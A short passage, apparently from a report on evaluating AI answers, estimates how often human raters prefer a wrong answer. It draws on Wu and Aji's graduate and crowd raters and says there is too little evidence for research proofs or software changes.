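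For factual questions, one end of the range comes from Wu and Aji's graduate raters, who compared correct answers with ones containing major errors. The other end comes from their crowd raters, who often preferred a longer answer with major errors to a shorter correct one. These ranges apply only to answers like the ones these raters compared. In ordinary long answers, even d depends on how strictly one defines an error. If a single wrong date makes an answer incorrect, many pairs that would count as one right and one wrong under a looser standard will count as both wrong.

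There is too little evidence to give a range for research-level proofs or for changes to whole software projects. The 21% derived from IMProofBench for proofs was only a rough guess, and no wrong-choice rate has been measured for the software changes.
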